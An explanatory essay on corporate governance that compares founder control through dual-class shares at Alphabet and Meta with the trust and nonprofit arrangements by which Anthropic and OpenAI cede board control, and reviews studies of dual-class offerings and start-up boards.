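# Founder control at technology companies and ceded control at AI labs

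## What does it mean for a founder to control a company or give control away?

Founder control is the ability of a company's founders to decide the outcome of stockholder votes, including the election of most directors, even if the other owners disagree. The founders of Google and Meta have it because they hold shares that carry extra votes. Under ceded control, a body with no financial stake in the company, rather than the founders or investors, chooses most of the directors. Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have adopted versions of this arrangement. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. OpenAI fits the definition only loosely because the Foundation owns a large stake in that company, although as a nonprofit it cannot pay out the gains to private owners.

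Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls who sits on its board. He holds 60.8% of the votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), and all twelve seats come up for election every year. The founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and first sold shares to the public in November 2026, have given up that control over a majority of their board. A small body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders have no vote on those seats. The contrast with Meta is weaker than it was, though, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public offering, also gives a company of the seven co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters.

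### From stockholders to the chief executive

Anthropic, like most large American companies, is a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware law, stockholders elect the directors. The directors then manage the business or direct those who do, according to the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter. They normally also choose the officers, most importantly the chief executive. According to Anthropic's 2023 post *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the chief executive and the rest of the leadership hire and manage the employees. Anyone who can replace a majority of the board can therefore indirectly replace the chief executive.

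Three powers run along this chain, and different people can hold them.

One form of control is the power to elect and remove directors. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove a director at any time, with or without cause. But a company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) may reserve certain seats for one class of stock, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Otherwise, a founder with most of the general vote could immediately remove a director whom a trust had appointed.

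Another form of control is the power to approve mergers and charter changes, which need the agreement of both the board and the stockholders. According to Open Casebook, an online law textbook, only the board can propose a charter amendment, and a majority of the outstanding shares must then approve it. Under the Delaware Code, some amendments also need a majority within a particular class of stock. A founder who has most of the general vote but does not choose most of the board can therefore block such changes but cannot start them. A trust that picks the board but has no general vote can start them through the board but needs the stockholders to approve them.

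Charters can also require more than a simple majority. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti, a Delaware judge, heard a case about a company whose board wanted to move its legal home to Nevada. The chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes, which made the simple majority required by statute "almost certain". The company's charter, however, required two thirds of the votes to change its own provisions. Someone with just under half the votes can easily lose a vote at that threshold.

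The remaining power is running the business, which belongs to the board rather than the stockholders, however many votes they hold. The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* adds that courts will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest make carefully and in good faith. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders generally, so electing a director does not give anyone the right to give that director orders. This has little practical effect at Meta, where Zuckerberg chairs the board, runs the company and casts most of the votes. It matters much more at Anthropic, where the Trust can choose directors but does not manage anything. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

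A board can have a power on paper and still be unable to use it effectively. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The board had the legal right to fire him but lacked the support of the employees and investors the company needed.

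### The arithmetic of extra votes

Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and founders who want to keep control usually arrange for a charter that does. Dual-class shares are two or more classes of stock with different numbers of votes per share. They let a company raise money from outside investors while leaving most of the votes with a few insiders, typically its founders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

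The most familiar version has ordinary shares with one vote and founders' shares with ten. Let x be the ten-vote class as a fraction of all voting shares. Its fraction of the votes is then

10x / (10x + (1 − x)) = 10x / (1 + 9x)

and this exceeds one half when 20x is greater than 1 + 9x, or in other words when x is greater than 1/11, about 9.1%. A company with 110 shares sits exactly at the break-even point if ten of them are founders' shares: those ten cast 100 votes, and so do the hundred ordinary ones. With k votes per founders' share the threshold becomes 1/(k + 1), so twenty-vote shares would bring it down to 4.8%. Non-voting stock lowers the necessary stake in the whole company further, because it counts toward ownership and not toward the ballot. (All this gives the majority to the class. A founder who shares the class with early investors or other insiders may still need their agreement.)

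A bare majority of votes can elect the whole board because Delaware's default rule is plurality voting, under which stockholders can cast their full number of votes again for every seat. In an example from Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 214*, a stockholder with 500 shares in an election for four directors can give up to 500 votes to each of four candidates. If the other stockholders have 300 shares between them, they lose every seat by 500 to 300. A charter may instead allow cumulative voting, which lets stockholders pool their votes across seats. The minority could then put all 1,200 of its votes (300 for each of four seats) behind one candidate. To shut that candidate out, the majority would have to give four others more than 1,200 votes each, but it has only 2,000 in total. Meta uses plurality voting, with both classes of stock voting together.

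Nasdaq treats a listed company as a "controlled company" when one holder or group has a majority of the voting power, and exempts it from the rules that require a mostly independent board and independent committees for pay and nominations. Meta has this status but chooses to keep a mostly independent board. Anthropic is also a controlled company, which shows that one can tell little from the label about who picks most of the directors.

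A stockholder can control a company with less than half the vote. Under Delaware's special rules for deals between a company and its controlling stockholder, a third of the votes can be enough if the holder also has authority over management and power equivalent to a majority holder's. The rules also count anyone with the right to choose a majority of the directors as a controlling stockholder. By that wording, the Trust could be a controlling stockholder of Anthropic, even though its share carries no right to any of the company's money.

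### Three ways of losing control

Founders can lose control through dilution if the company issues new stock and they do not buy their portion of it. A founder with 60 of a company's 100 one-vote shares has 60% of the votes, but only 40% after the company sells 50 new shares to the public. Shares with ten votes each only delay the problem. Ten of them have a majority over 90 ordinary shares, with 100 votes to 90, but lose it once the company issues ten more ordinary shares. Anthropic's founders avoided this by fixing their share's vote as a percentage, which new stock cannot dilute.

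Even then, outsiders may not be able to take control of the board immediately. If Meta's shares with ten votes each ever carry less than half of the total votes, its directors will automatically move to staggered three-year terms. Stockholders would then elect about a third of the directors each year, so a hostile majority would ordinarily need two annual meetings to replace most of them.

Founders also give board seats to venture investors. A fund that invests in a young company often buys preferred stock, which can carry the right to elect a director. Anthropic created such a seat for its later investors in 2023. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, still lists it as one of the seven board seats shortly before the public offering. A founder who grants enough of these seats can lose control of the board while remaining the largest stockholder.

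The rarer way to give control away is to let a disinterested body choose directors, and only this counts as ceded control. A disinterested body has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic, for example, states that its trustees hold no equity and do not share in its profits. Founders who accept dilution or investor board seats usually do so to raise capital, and almost every founder who needs capital makes some concession of this kind. Trustees bring no investment, so founders who give them this power must have other reasons, though not necessarily selfless ones, since a reputation for restraint can also be useful.

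A person can be disinterested without being independent of the founders. For example, an old friend of the chief executive would count as disinterested if the friend owned no stock. Delaware law has a stricter standard for a "disinterested director," who must have no material stake in the particular transaction and no close family, financial or professional tie to someone who does.

A company's legal form also does not by itself transfer control. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Greco and Guarnera (2026) report in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that a Delaware court applied this to sales of control in July 2026, holding that directors of such companies need not pursue the highest price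 to the exclusion of everything else. The form widens what directors may consider but does not change who elects them. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, only stockholders with a sufficiently large holding can sue to enforce the balance. Anthropic gave much the same reason for adding a trust, saying that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to anyone on the public's behalf.

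### Five tests for a grant of control

Some grants of control give away far more than others. Five questions help to tell them apart, and Anthropic's Trust shows how much can depend on the answers.

1. Who picks the body's members? Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, who helped to design the arrangement as the company's outside counsel, add that the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. Founders who help to choose the first members may go on influencing the body for years, because those members choose the next ones.

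2. Who can remove them? If the founders can dismiss the members at will, they have lent their power and can call it back. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which leaves the decision on whether to keep a trustee with the other trustees.

3. How many directors does the body elect? A minority of seats gives it a voice, and a majority lets it decide. But the count of seats can mislead. Before the public offering, according to loops, Anthropic's chief executive could break a tied board vote, at a time when one of the Trust's four seats was empty and a three-to-three split was possible. There is a further catch since the offering, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 described in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026): a committee of the board can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for one "designated" seat of the four, and send the matter to a vote of employees. The Trust needs all four seats for its majority.

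4. What other votes do the founders keep? Anthropic's founders can elect the other three directors and can block a merger or charter change that needs a majority of the general vote. A founder who kept no votes beyond an ordinary stockholder's would have given up much more, even if the trust elected the same number of directors.

5. Who can undo the grant? Morley and colleagues describe three routes for changing the Trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. And a large enough supermajority of stockholders can act without the trustees' consent, with the required supermajority rising over time. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check the current threshold there, or whether the founders' special votes count toward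 it.

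## How do the founders of Google and Meta keep control?

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, together hold 52.7% of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, according to the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Almost all of these votes come from shares with ten votes each, which turn into one-vote shares when the holder sells them. The founders' majorities took years to build, and both companies later tried to protect them by creating stock with no votes.

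### Google's ten-vote shares

When Google went public in 2004, it sold Class A shares with one vote each, while the founders and many other existing holders had Class B shares with ten. Page wrote in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* that this structure would make it harder for outsiders to take over or influence the company, and easier for its managers to accept a bad quarter for a long-term project. He wanted to be able to fund ideas with, for example, a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. His precedents were mostly newspapers, such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, whose owners had used dual-class shares to protect serious reporting from swings in profit. He told new investors that their votes would give them little influence over strategy, and he acknowledged that studies disagreed about whether dual-class structures hurt share prices.

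Page argued that the dual-class structure would serve the public as well as investors. He wrote that a society needs free and unbiased access to good information, and that Google therefore had a responsibility to the world, which the structure would help it meet. AI developers that ceded control have also said they wanted to protect a public purpose from commercial pressure. But Page entrusted that purpose to the founders and did not propose giving anyone the power to remove them if they neglected it.

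At the time of the offering, Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, together had 37.6% of the votes, which was short of a majority. The executives and directors as a group had 61.4%. Page predicted that the founders' control would grow as shares changed hands, because Class B shares lost nine of their ten votes when early investors sold them. For example, if a company has 80 one-vote shares and 20 ten-vote shares, and the founders own ten of the ten-vote shares, they have 100 of 280 votes, or 36%. If the other holders of ten-vote shares sell all of theirs, those shares drop to one vote each, and the founders have 100 of 190 votes, or 53%.

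By 2013 Page and Brin had 56.1% of Google's votes but only about 15% of the economic interest, according to the law journal article *Protecting Public Shareholders* (Lee, 2015).

### Stock with no votes

The founders could still lose their voting majority by selling their own shares, or as Google issued new Class A shares to pay employees and buy other companies. In April 2012 Page and Brin announced a remedy in Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*. Every stockholder would receive one new non-voting Class C share for each share they held. This worked like an ordinary two-for-one stock split and did not immediately change anyone's voting power. But Google could then use Class C stock to pay employees and the owners of companies it bought, without diluting the founders' votes. The plan also fitted stock exchange rules. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange do not let a listed company create a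 new class with more votes than its existing shares, but Lee notes that they do allow new shares with no votes.

A committee of independent directors spent 15 months considering the plan and negotiated some limits. The most important was a "stapling" agreement, under which a founder who sold a Class C share would also have to sell a Class B share or convert it into Class A. The plan passed at the annual meeting in June 2012, even though 85.3% of the Class A vote went against it. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, had written in April that he expected the plan to pass because Page, Brin and Schmidt held most of the votes and supported it.

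A Massachusetts pension fund sued, alleging that the founders and directors had breached their duties to stockholders, according to Fortune's *The truth about Google's stock split* (2013). Liedtke (2013) reported that Google settled in June 2013, just before the trial. The Delaware court that approved the settlement that October thought the founders had most likely proposed the new stock to prolong their voting control. Google's lawyers did not really dispute this, but argued that prolonging the founders' control was good for the company.

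Under the settlement, the founders could get out of the stapling agreement only if the board approved unanimously, and only after a 30-day delay in which stockholders could go to court. Google also promised to compensate holders of Class C shares if the lack of a vote made their shares trade at a discount. If the discount averaged between 1% and 2% over the first year of trading, Google would pay a fifth of it, rising to all of it at 5%. Google had argued that there would be little difference in price, because the founders could outvote everyone else anyway. The discount turned out to be between 1% and 2%, so investors apparently put some value on a vote even when it could not decide anything. CBS News reported in 2015 that on an earlier calculation Google would have owed about $593 million. That May, holders received 0.0027455 of a Class C share for each one they had, according to DTCC's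 *Important Notice* (2015). The notice does not link this to the settlement, but the amount is what the formula gives for a discount of about 1.4%.

Lee argues that the compensation didn't address the main harm. Without the Class C stock, public stockholders would probably have gained control eventually as Google issued voting shares to hire people and buy companies, and the settlement did almost nothing to restore that prospect. It required the independent directors to consider the interests of Class A holders only when an acquisition used more than ten million Class C shares, worth over $5 billion at the time. The stapling agreement would also end permanently if the founders' voting power ever fell below 34%, even if they later bought more votes.

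The numbers for 2026 support this criticism. On April 6 Alphabet had 5.82 billion Class A shares and 836 million Class B shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, also counts 5.46 billion Class C shares. Class B therefore makes up 6.9% of all the stock but carries 58.9% of the votes. If each Class C share had one vote, Class B would carry only about 43%. A prospectus from Alphabet (2026) still put Class B at 58.83% of the votes after a later sale of Class A and Class C stock.

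Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, so neither controls Alphabet alone, and their joint majority is fairly thin. Based on the April share counts, they could convert and sell about 71 million of their 748 million Class B shares, or 9.5%, before falling below half of the votes, assuming nobody else's holdings changed. They sit on the board but no longer run the company, where Sundar Pichai is chief executive. Their Class B shares kept ten votes each when they stepped back. Their control extends to Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab.

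### How Zuckerberg built his majority

Zuckerberg controlled the board of Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) long before the company went public. In *The Facebook Effect* (2010), the journalist David Kirkpatrick gives much of the credit to Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, whose investors had forced him out of an earlier start-up. Parker negotiated terms with Facebook's early investors that left them with a minority of the board seats. When he left in 2005, Zuckerberg gained control of his seat and then controlled three of the five.

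Zuckerberg's control mattered in 2006, when Yahoo offered about $1 billion for Facebook. Peter Thiel and Jim Breyer, the two investors on the board, were inclined to take the offer seriously, but Zuckerberg turned it down.

In 2009 Facebook converted its existing stock into Class B shares with ten votes each, to prepare for selling one-vote Class A shares to the public. When it filed for its public offering in February 2012, Zuckerberg had about 57% of the votes, but roughly half of these were proxies from other stockholders, who had agreed to let him vote their shares. He no longer needs proxies for a majority because, as at Google, other early holders sold and their shares lost the extra votes. He now owns 99.8% of the Class B stock. By the share counts in Meta's proxy statement, he has 60.8% of the votes with about 13.5% of the company's shares.

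In December 2015 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give 99% of their Facebook shares to philanthropic work during their lives. If he had sold that many ten-vote shares, he would eventually have lost his voting majority. The following April, Facebook proposed issuing two new non-voting Class C shares for every existing share, a version of Google's solution. Zuckerberg could then have given away all of his new shares, or two thirds of his economic stake, without losing any votes. The plan would also have cut the smallest stake that could give him a majority from about 9% of the company to about 3%.

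Unlike Google's plan, this one would in most circumstances have converted Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares into ordinary shares if he died or left the company's leadership.

Stockholders approved the plan in June 2016, thanks to Zuckerberg's own votes, and some of them sued to stop it. They criticized the committee of directors that had negotiated with him on behalf of the other stockholders. Court filings showed that one of its three members, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had texted Zuckerberg during the negotiations to update and coach him. (Andreessen is still a director of Meta, which counts him as independent.) In September 2017, days before a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify, Facebook withdrew the plan. Zuckerberg said the share price had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and keep voting control for at least twenty years. This still looks plausible,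 since he could now sell about 111 million of his 342 million ten-vote shares, almost a third, before losing his majority.

The withdrawal also removed the limit tied to his leadership.

### How little an outside majority can change

Investors who dislike these arrangements can put a proposal to the annual meeting. NorthStar Asset Management (2026) asked Meta's stockholders to support a plan to give every share one vote, and suggested phasing out the extra votes over about seven years. It argued that founder control had shielded the company's managers from the consequences of repeated failures. It cited a $190 million settlement of stockholders' claims that directors had failed to prevent privacy violations, and a $214 billion fall in Meta's market value in October 2025 after the company's spending on AI alarmed investors. Meta's board replied that the structure lets it focus on the long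 term, that every director except Zuckerberg is independent, and that various studies had found no harm to performance.

The proposal failed on May 27, 2026. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives 1.31 billion votes in favour and 3.65 billion against, which is 26.5% support. Without Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes against, support was 85.2%, according to the newsletter writer corpgov in *Meta AGM Results*.

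Meta does not publish results by class or by holder, so this calculation assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal. The totals leave little doubt that he did, because he has far more votes than were cast in favour and there were only 8 million abstentions. Low turnout does not explain the result, since the votes in favour came to about 60% of all the votes that Zuckerberg does not hold, including those not cast.

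Alphabet's stockholders voted on a similar proposal in June, with a similar outcome. It received 31.1% of the vote, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that it received 95.9% when Class B shares are excluded. That estimate excludes all Class B shares, not just Page and Brin's, so it is not quite comparable with the figure for Meta.

Even a majority vote for these proposals would not have ended the extra votes. The proposals are only requests to the board, and a charter amendment that took votes away from Class B would need separate approval from Class B shareholders, among whom Zuckerberg holds nearly all the votes.

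The election of directors at the same meeting was just as lopsided. John Elkann, who had attended only about 70% of his board and committee meetings in 2025, kept his seat with 82.7% support. By corpgov's figures, he would have had 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes. He would still have kept his seat, because directors are elected by plurality and nobody ran against him. But a rival candidate put forward by other stockholders would have had no chance against Zuckerberg's majority, which may be why nobody ran.

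### Should founder control expire?

The best-known academic defence of founder control is *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani. They argue that some founders believe in a strategy they cannot prove to investors, either because the evidence is hard to communicate or because reasonable people disagree about it. Investors who can remove such a founder may do so before the strategy has had time to work, and control protects the founder against this. If the founder turns out to be right, investors gain in proportion to their shares, so they may willingly buy stock with little voting power. Goshen and Hamdani distinguish these founders from those who use control to take money out of the company at the other stockholders' expense. They want courts to police self-dealing strictly but leave business decisions to the person in control.

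Some good examples support this view. The Google letter of 2012 describes Android, Google's phone software, which took over three years to reach its first handset and about three more to catch on. Zuckerberg's refusal of Yahoo's $1 billion offer is a stronger example, since Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion in 2026. But these examples were chosen because they succeeded, and the same freedom protects projects that may never pay off. Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division, accounted for 18% of the company's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. Outside stockholders cannot stop that spending, even if they disagree with Zuckerberg.

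In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, also law professors, accept for the sake of argument that founder control can make sense at the start, but they object to its lasting forever. A founder who was the best leader at the public offering may no longer be the best twenty years later, when the market has changed or the founder has aged. One of their examples is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties while others fought in court over his mental capacity.

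Founders also tend to sell shares over time, which leaves them with less to lose from their own mistakes. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that this makes them unlikely to give up control even when doing so would benefit stockholders as a group. Suppose that giving every share an equal vote would make Meta worth $10 billion more. Zuckerberg's 13.5% stake would gain $1.35 billion. If control is worth more than that to him, he would refuse, and the other stockholders would miss out on $8.65 billion. They could not easily pay him to change his mind, because millions of them would have to organize to do it.

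Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore recommend a "sunset", a date on which the extra votes end unless stockholders unaffiliated with the founder vote to extend them. Companies can also tie a sunset to an event. Facebook's 2016 plan, for example, tied one to Zuckerberg's departure.

Most evidence suggests that investors value dual-class structures less as companies age. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar single-class companies in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018). Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly at first, but on average the advantage disappeared within six to nine years of the public offering. In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared companies with permanent dual-class structures to those whose structures had a sunset. The two groups had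 similar valuations soon after their offerings, but seven or more years later, the companies with permanent structures were trading at a substantial discount.

Neither comparison proves that sunsets cause the difference. Founders decide whether to accept a sunset, and those who do may be more confident in their business or better at running it. Few companies had reached their sunset dates when Jackson spoke, so the data mostly reflect promises to end founder control rather than its actual end. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon add in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) that any fixed date is arbitrary and that founders may behave badly as it approaches, for example by pushing through a deal that suits them while they still can.

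On balance, the case for founder control is much stronger for a young company than for one as old as Alphabet or Meta, which went public 22 and 14 years ago. Their financial success shows that permanent control does not necessarily ruin a company, but not how they would have done without it. Both sides of this debate assume that either the founder or the investors should have the last word, and they rarely consider giving it to a body with no financial stake.

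### Meta's Oversight Board

Zuckerberg did hand one kind of decision to outsiders. In 2018 he proposed an independent body to hear appeals over what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. That body, the Oversight Board, took its first cases in 2020. Its members include lawyers, academics and journalists. Meta has promised to follow the board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies, but the company can reject those recommendations.

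The Oversight Board's structure resembles Anthropic's in one respect, since Facebook set up a trust to keep the board separate from the company. Facebook put $130 million into the trust at the start so that the board would not have to ask for money each year. The board's members have sometimes used their independence. In May 2021 they upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but said the suspension could not be open-ended. Facebook then set it at two years.

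The Oversight Board's members have authority only over content, however. They elect none of Meta's directors and cannot remove its chief executive, so the Oversight Board is not an example of ceded control. Meta can also rewrite the rules they apply. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April the Oversight Board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", which NorthStar's proposal quotes in Meta's proxy statement, but it had no power to reverse the new policy as a whole. The Oversight Board also depends on Meta for money in the long run, since the original $130 million was not enough and the company agreed to add another $150 million in 2022.

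## How common is founder control among technology companies?

Shares with extra votes, like those held by Google's and Meta's founders, have become common at technology companies that go public. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had a dual-class structure, which includes such shares, up from 3 of 53 in 2014. The figures come from *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), in which the finance professor Jay Ritter gives counts for every year since 1980. The counts don't measure how many founders control their companies, because other people often hold the extra votes, and many founders lose control to investors long before a public offering.

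### Counting dual-class offerings

| Years | Technology | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 of 53 (5.7%) | 18 of 153 (11.8%) |
| 2015 | 14 of 38 (36.8%) | 8 of 80 (10.0%) |
| 2021 | 56 of 121 (46.3%) | 47 of 190 (24.7%) |
| 2025 | 15 of 31 (48.4%) | 22 of 59 (37.3%) |
| 1980–2014 | 162 of 2,973 (5.4%) | 474 of 5,094 (9.3%) |
| 2015–2025 | 162 of 392 (41.3%) | 163 of 884 (18.4%) |
| 1980–2025 | 324 of 3,365 (9.6%) | 637 of 5,978 (10.7%) |

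Dual-class shares became much more common in technology offerings from 2015, so the 9.6% figure for the whole period doesn't represent the years before or after that change well. Half of the 324 dual-class technology offerings came in 2015 or later, although those years had less than an eighth of all technology offerings. Before 2015, technology companies were less likely than others to have dual-class shares. Figures for single years can also mislead, because some years had very few offerings. In 2022, only six technology companies in the data went public, three of them with dual-class shares.

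Ritter counts a company as dual-class if it has two or more classes of stock after the offering. His technology category includes internet and telecoms companies but not biotech. He excludes offerings priced below $5 a share, banks, investment funds, property trusts and SPACs (shell companies that raise money to buy another business). He also excludes American depositary receipts, the form in which many foreign companies list in New York, and 13 technology companies that listed their shares directly, without a conventional offering.

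Counting companies also understates how much of the industry is dual-class, because the biggest companies are the most likely to have dual-class shares. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that dual-class companies made up about 95% of technology offerings by market value in 2020 to 2022, and again in 2025.

### Who holds the extra votes?

Founders controlled just under half of the dual-class companies that went public between 1994 and 2019. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues, 2021) bases this finding on the filings of 607 dual-class companies, out of 5,907 companies that went public in that period. Parent companies controlled the next largest group. When the restaurant chain Chipotle went public in 2006, for instance, McDonald's had 87% of the votes. Private equity firms, venture capital funds, families and managers who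 were not founders controlled most of the rest.

The figure of "just under half" is too high by the definition of founder control used here. Aggarwal and colleagues count a founder as the controller if the founder has more than half of the votes or more than twice as many as any other stockholder. Reid Hoffman qualified at LinkedIn with 39.4% of the votes because the next largest holder had 17.8%, but the other stockholders could have outvoted him if they had united.

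Field and Lowry (2022), in *Bucking the Trend*, studied 6,143 American initial public offerings from 1988 to 2017. About 22% of the dual-class companies were carve-outs, in which a parent company sells part of a subsidiary to the public. Within five years, 30% of these carve-outs had moved to a single class of shares, compared with 6% of other dual-class companies. In an earlier presentation of the work, Field and Lowry examined dual-class companies with a founder as chief executive or chair. The chief executive had less than half of the votes in 72% of them. Several founders could still have joint control, as at Google, but in 30% of these companies all the directors and officers together lacked a majority.

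Many founders also lead companies without having any extra votes. Adams and Ferreira studied 3,290 offerings in all industries from 2000 to 2025, and found that a founder was chief executive at 47% of dual-class companies and 38% of single-class ones when they went public. Single-class companies are much more numerous, so by their figures only about one founder-led company in six was dual-class.

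Amazon and Nvidia both went public in the 1990s with one class of common stock, and their founders, Jeff Bezos and Jensen Huang, each went on to run his company for more than twenty years. A founder in that position keeps the job only as long as the board and stockholders want. By contrast, Elon Musk has over 80% of the votes and about 42% of the economic interest at SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 with ten-vote shares. Tesla has a single class, and in 2025 Musk defended his demand for more control there by saying he was not comfortable building "a robot army" at a company that might then oust him.

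Extra votes seem to make only a modest difference to whether founders stay on as chief executive. Among companies still listed seven years after their offering, 75% of founding chief executives at dual-class companies still held the job, against 67% at single-class companies. Adams and Ferreira also found almost no difference in how long companies took to replace a founding chief executive, when they did so: 5.2 years at dual-class companies and 5.4 at single-class ones. The second comparison excludes founders who never left and those whose companies were sold.

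### Why founders gained bargaining power

Founder-controlled companies account for most of the rise in dual-class offerings. Aggarwal and colleagues found that they went from 3% of all offerings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019, while the share of dual-class companies with other kinds of controller stayed about the same. They attribute the rise to founders gaining bargaining power over investors, chiefly because it became easier for founders to raise money without going public.

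A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Suppose a founder values full control of the company at $40 million and the right to all its future dividends at $60 million. The company needs money, and the founder can raise it by selling a 20% stake, either privately or in a public offering. Also suppose that the value of control falls in proportion to the founder's votes.

- If the founder sells the stake privately, she keeps 80% of both, worth $80 million to her.
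- An offering of ordinary one-vote shares would leave her with the same 80%, but offerings sometimes fail. With a 95% chance of success (and nothing if it fails), it is worth $76 million to her, so she stays private.
- If her own shares have ten votes each, she keeps 97.6% of the votes after the offering. That makes it worth about $83 million, and she goes public.

Now suppose private money is scarce, and private investors want 30% of the company for the same sum. Selling to them would leave the founder with only $70 million, so she would accept the ordinary offering. Plentiful private capital therefore lets founders refuse to go public without extra votes, even if they never take the private money.

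To test this, Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much money venture capital funds had raised for each industry but not yet invested. They compared each industry with itself over time so that permanent differences between industries would not affect the result. When an industry had about $30 billion more of this uninvested money, a company going public was 3 percentage points more likely to have a founder in control through dual-class shares. This is a large effect, since only 4.8% of all companies in the sample had a founder with such control. More uninvested money was not associated with more control by parent companies or private equity firms, which do not usually bargain with venture investors. The result also held after the researchers accounted for rising share prices and other signs that public investors were unusually keen on an industry.

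Founders also gain bargaining power when they need less money. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet, so software start-ups no longer had to buy as many servers before they knew whether their product would sell. Aggarwal and colleagues compared industries that benefited from cloud computing with those that did not, before and after 2006. Founder control through dual-class shares grew more in the industries that benefited, especially among companies with venture capital backing. Veeva, a cloud software company, is an extreme case. It had raised only $7 million of venture capital before its dual-class offering in 2013, and was worth $4.4 billion soon afterwards.

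This explains how founders got control, but not why they wanted it. Adams and Ferreira point out that founders could have used the same bargaining power to get a higher price for their shares. Field and Lowry think that many founders want to avoid being held to account. They cite the votes of mutual funds, which have their clients' money at stake. Funds were 6.7% less likely to support directors at newly public dual-class companies, and their opposition was stronger where managers' share of the votes far exceeded their share of ownership, or where Field and Lowry saw a higher risk of self-serving management.

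I would not be surprised if some founders fit that description, but fund votes are weak evidence about motives.

One of the four warning signs in Field and Lowry's measure of that risk is a founder serving as chief executive or chair, so funds that simply distrusted founders would produce much the same pattern. A founder with an unpopular but sound strategy would want the extra votes as much as one who wanted an easy life.

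### Losing control before the public offering

Most start-ups never go public, and in private companies founders give up control much more often. In *The Founder's Dilemma* (2011), Noam Wasserman analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. Only 40% still had the job in the fourth year, and fewer than 25% led their company's public offering. *Do You Want To Be Rich, Or Do You Want To Be King?* (2016), a short introduction to a video of Wasserman, gives a somewhat lower replacement rate of almost 50% after four years, and says that 75% of those replaced were fired.

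Founders accept this risk because they need other people's money and skills. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, gave investors three of the five board seats over two rounds of financing. When the company needed a third round, the board replaced him with a more experienced chief executive, who later sold Wily for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could not have achieved that himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his removal. At his next company, New Relic, he paid the early costs himself for as long as he could and kept control of the board.

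Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, tells Cirne's story and tries to measure the trade-off, using data on 6,130 American start-ups. He distinguishes two levels of control, a majority of the board and the chief executive's job. Each level the founder kept was associated with a 17% to 22% lower valuation. These figures may overstate how much keeping control reduces a company's valuation. Investors compete to fund the most promising start-ups and ask for board seats in return, so some founders may have kept control because no investor found their company attractive enough to want a seat.

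The best data on boards come from *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025), which covers 7,780 venture-backed start-ups between 2002 and 2017. At the first round of financing, executives had a majority of the board in 47% of start-ups. By the fourth round, investors had a majority in 62%. In between, neither group had a majority on many boards. A typical board after the second round had two executives, two investors and one independent director, who could break a tie.

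These figures probably overstate founders' control, because Ewens and Malenko count all executives on the board together, including any chief executive investors hired to replace the founder.

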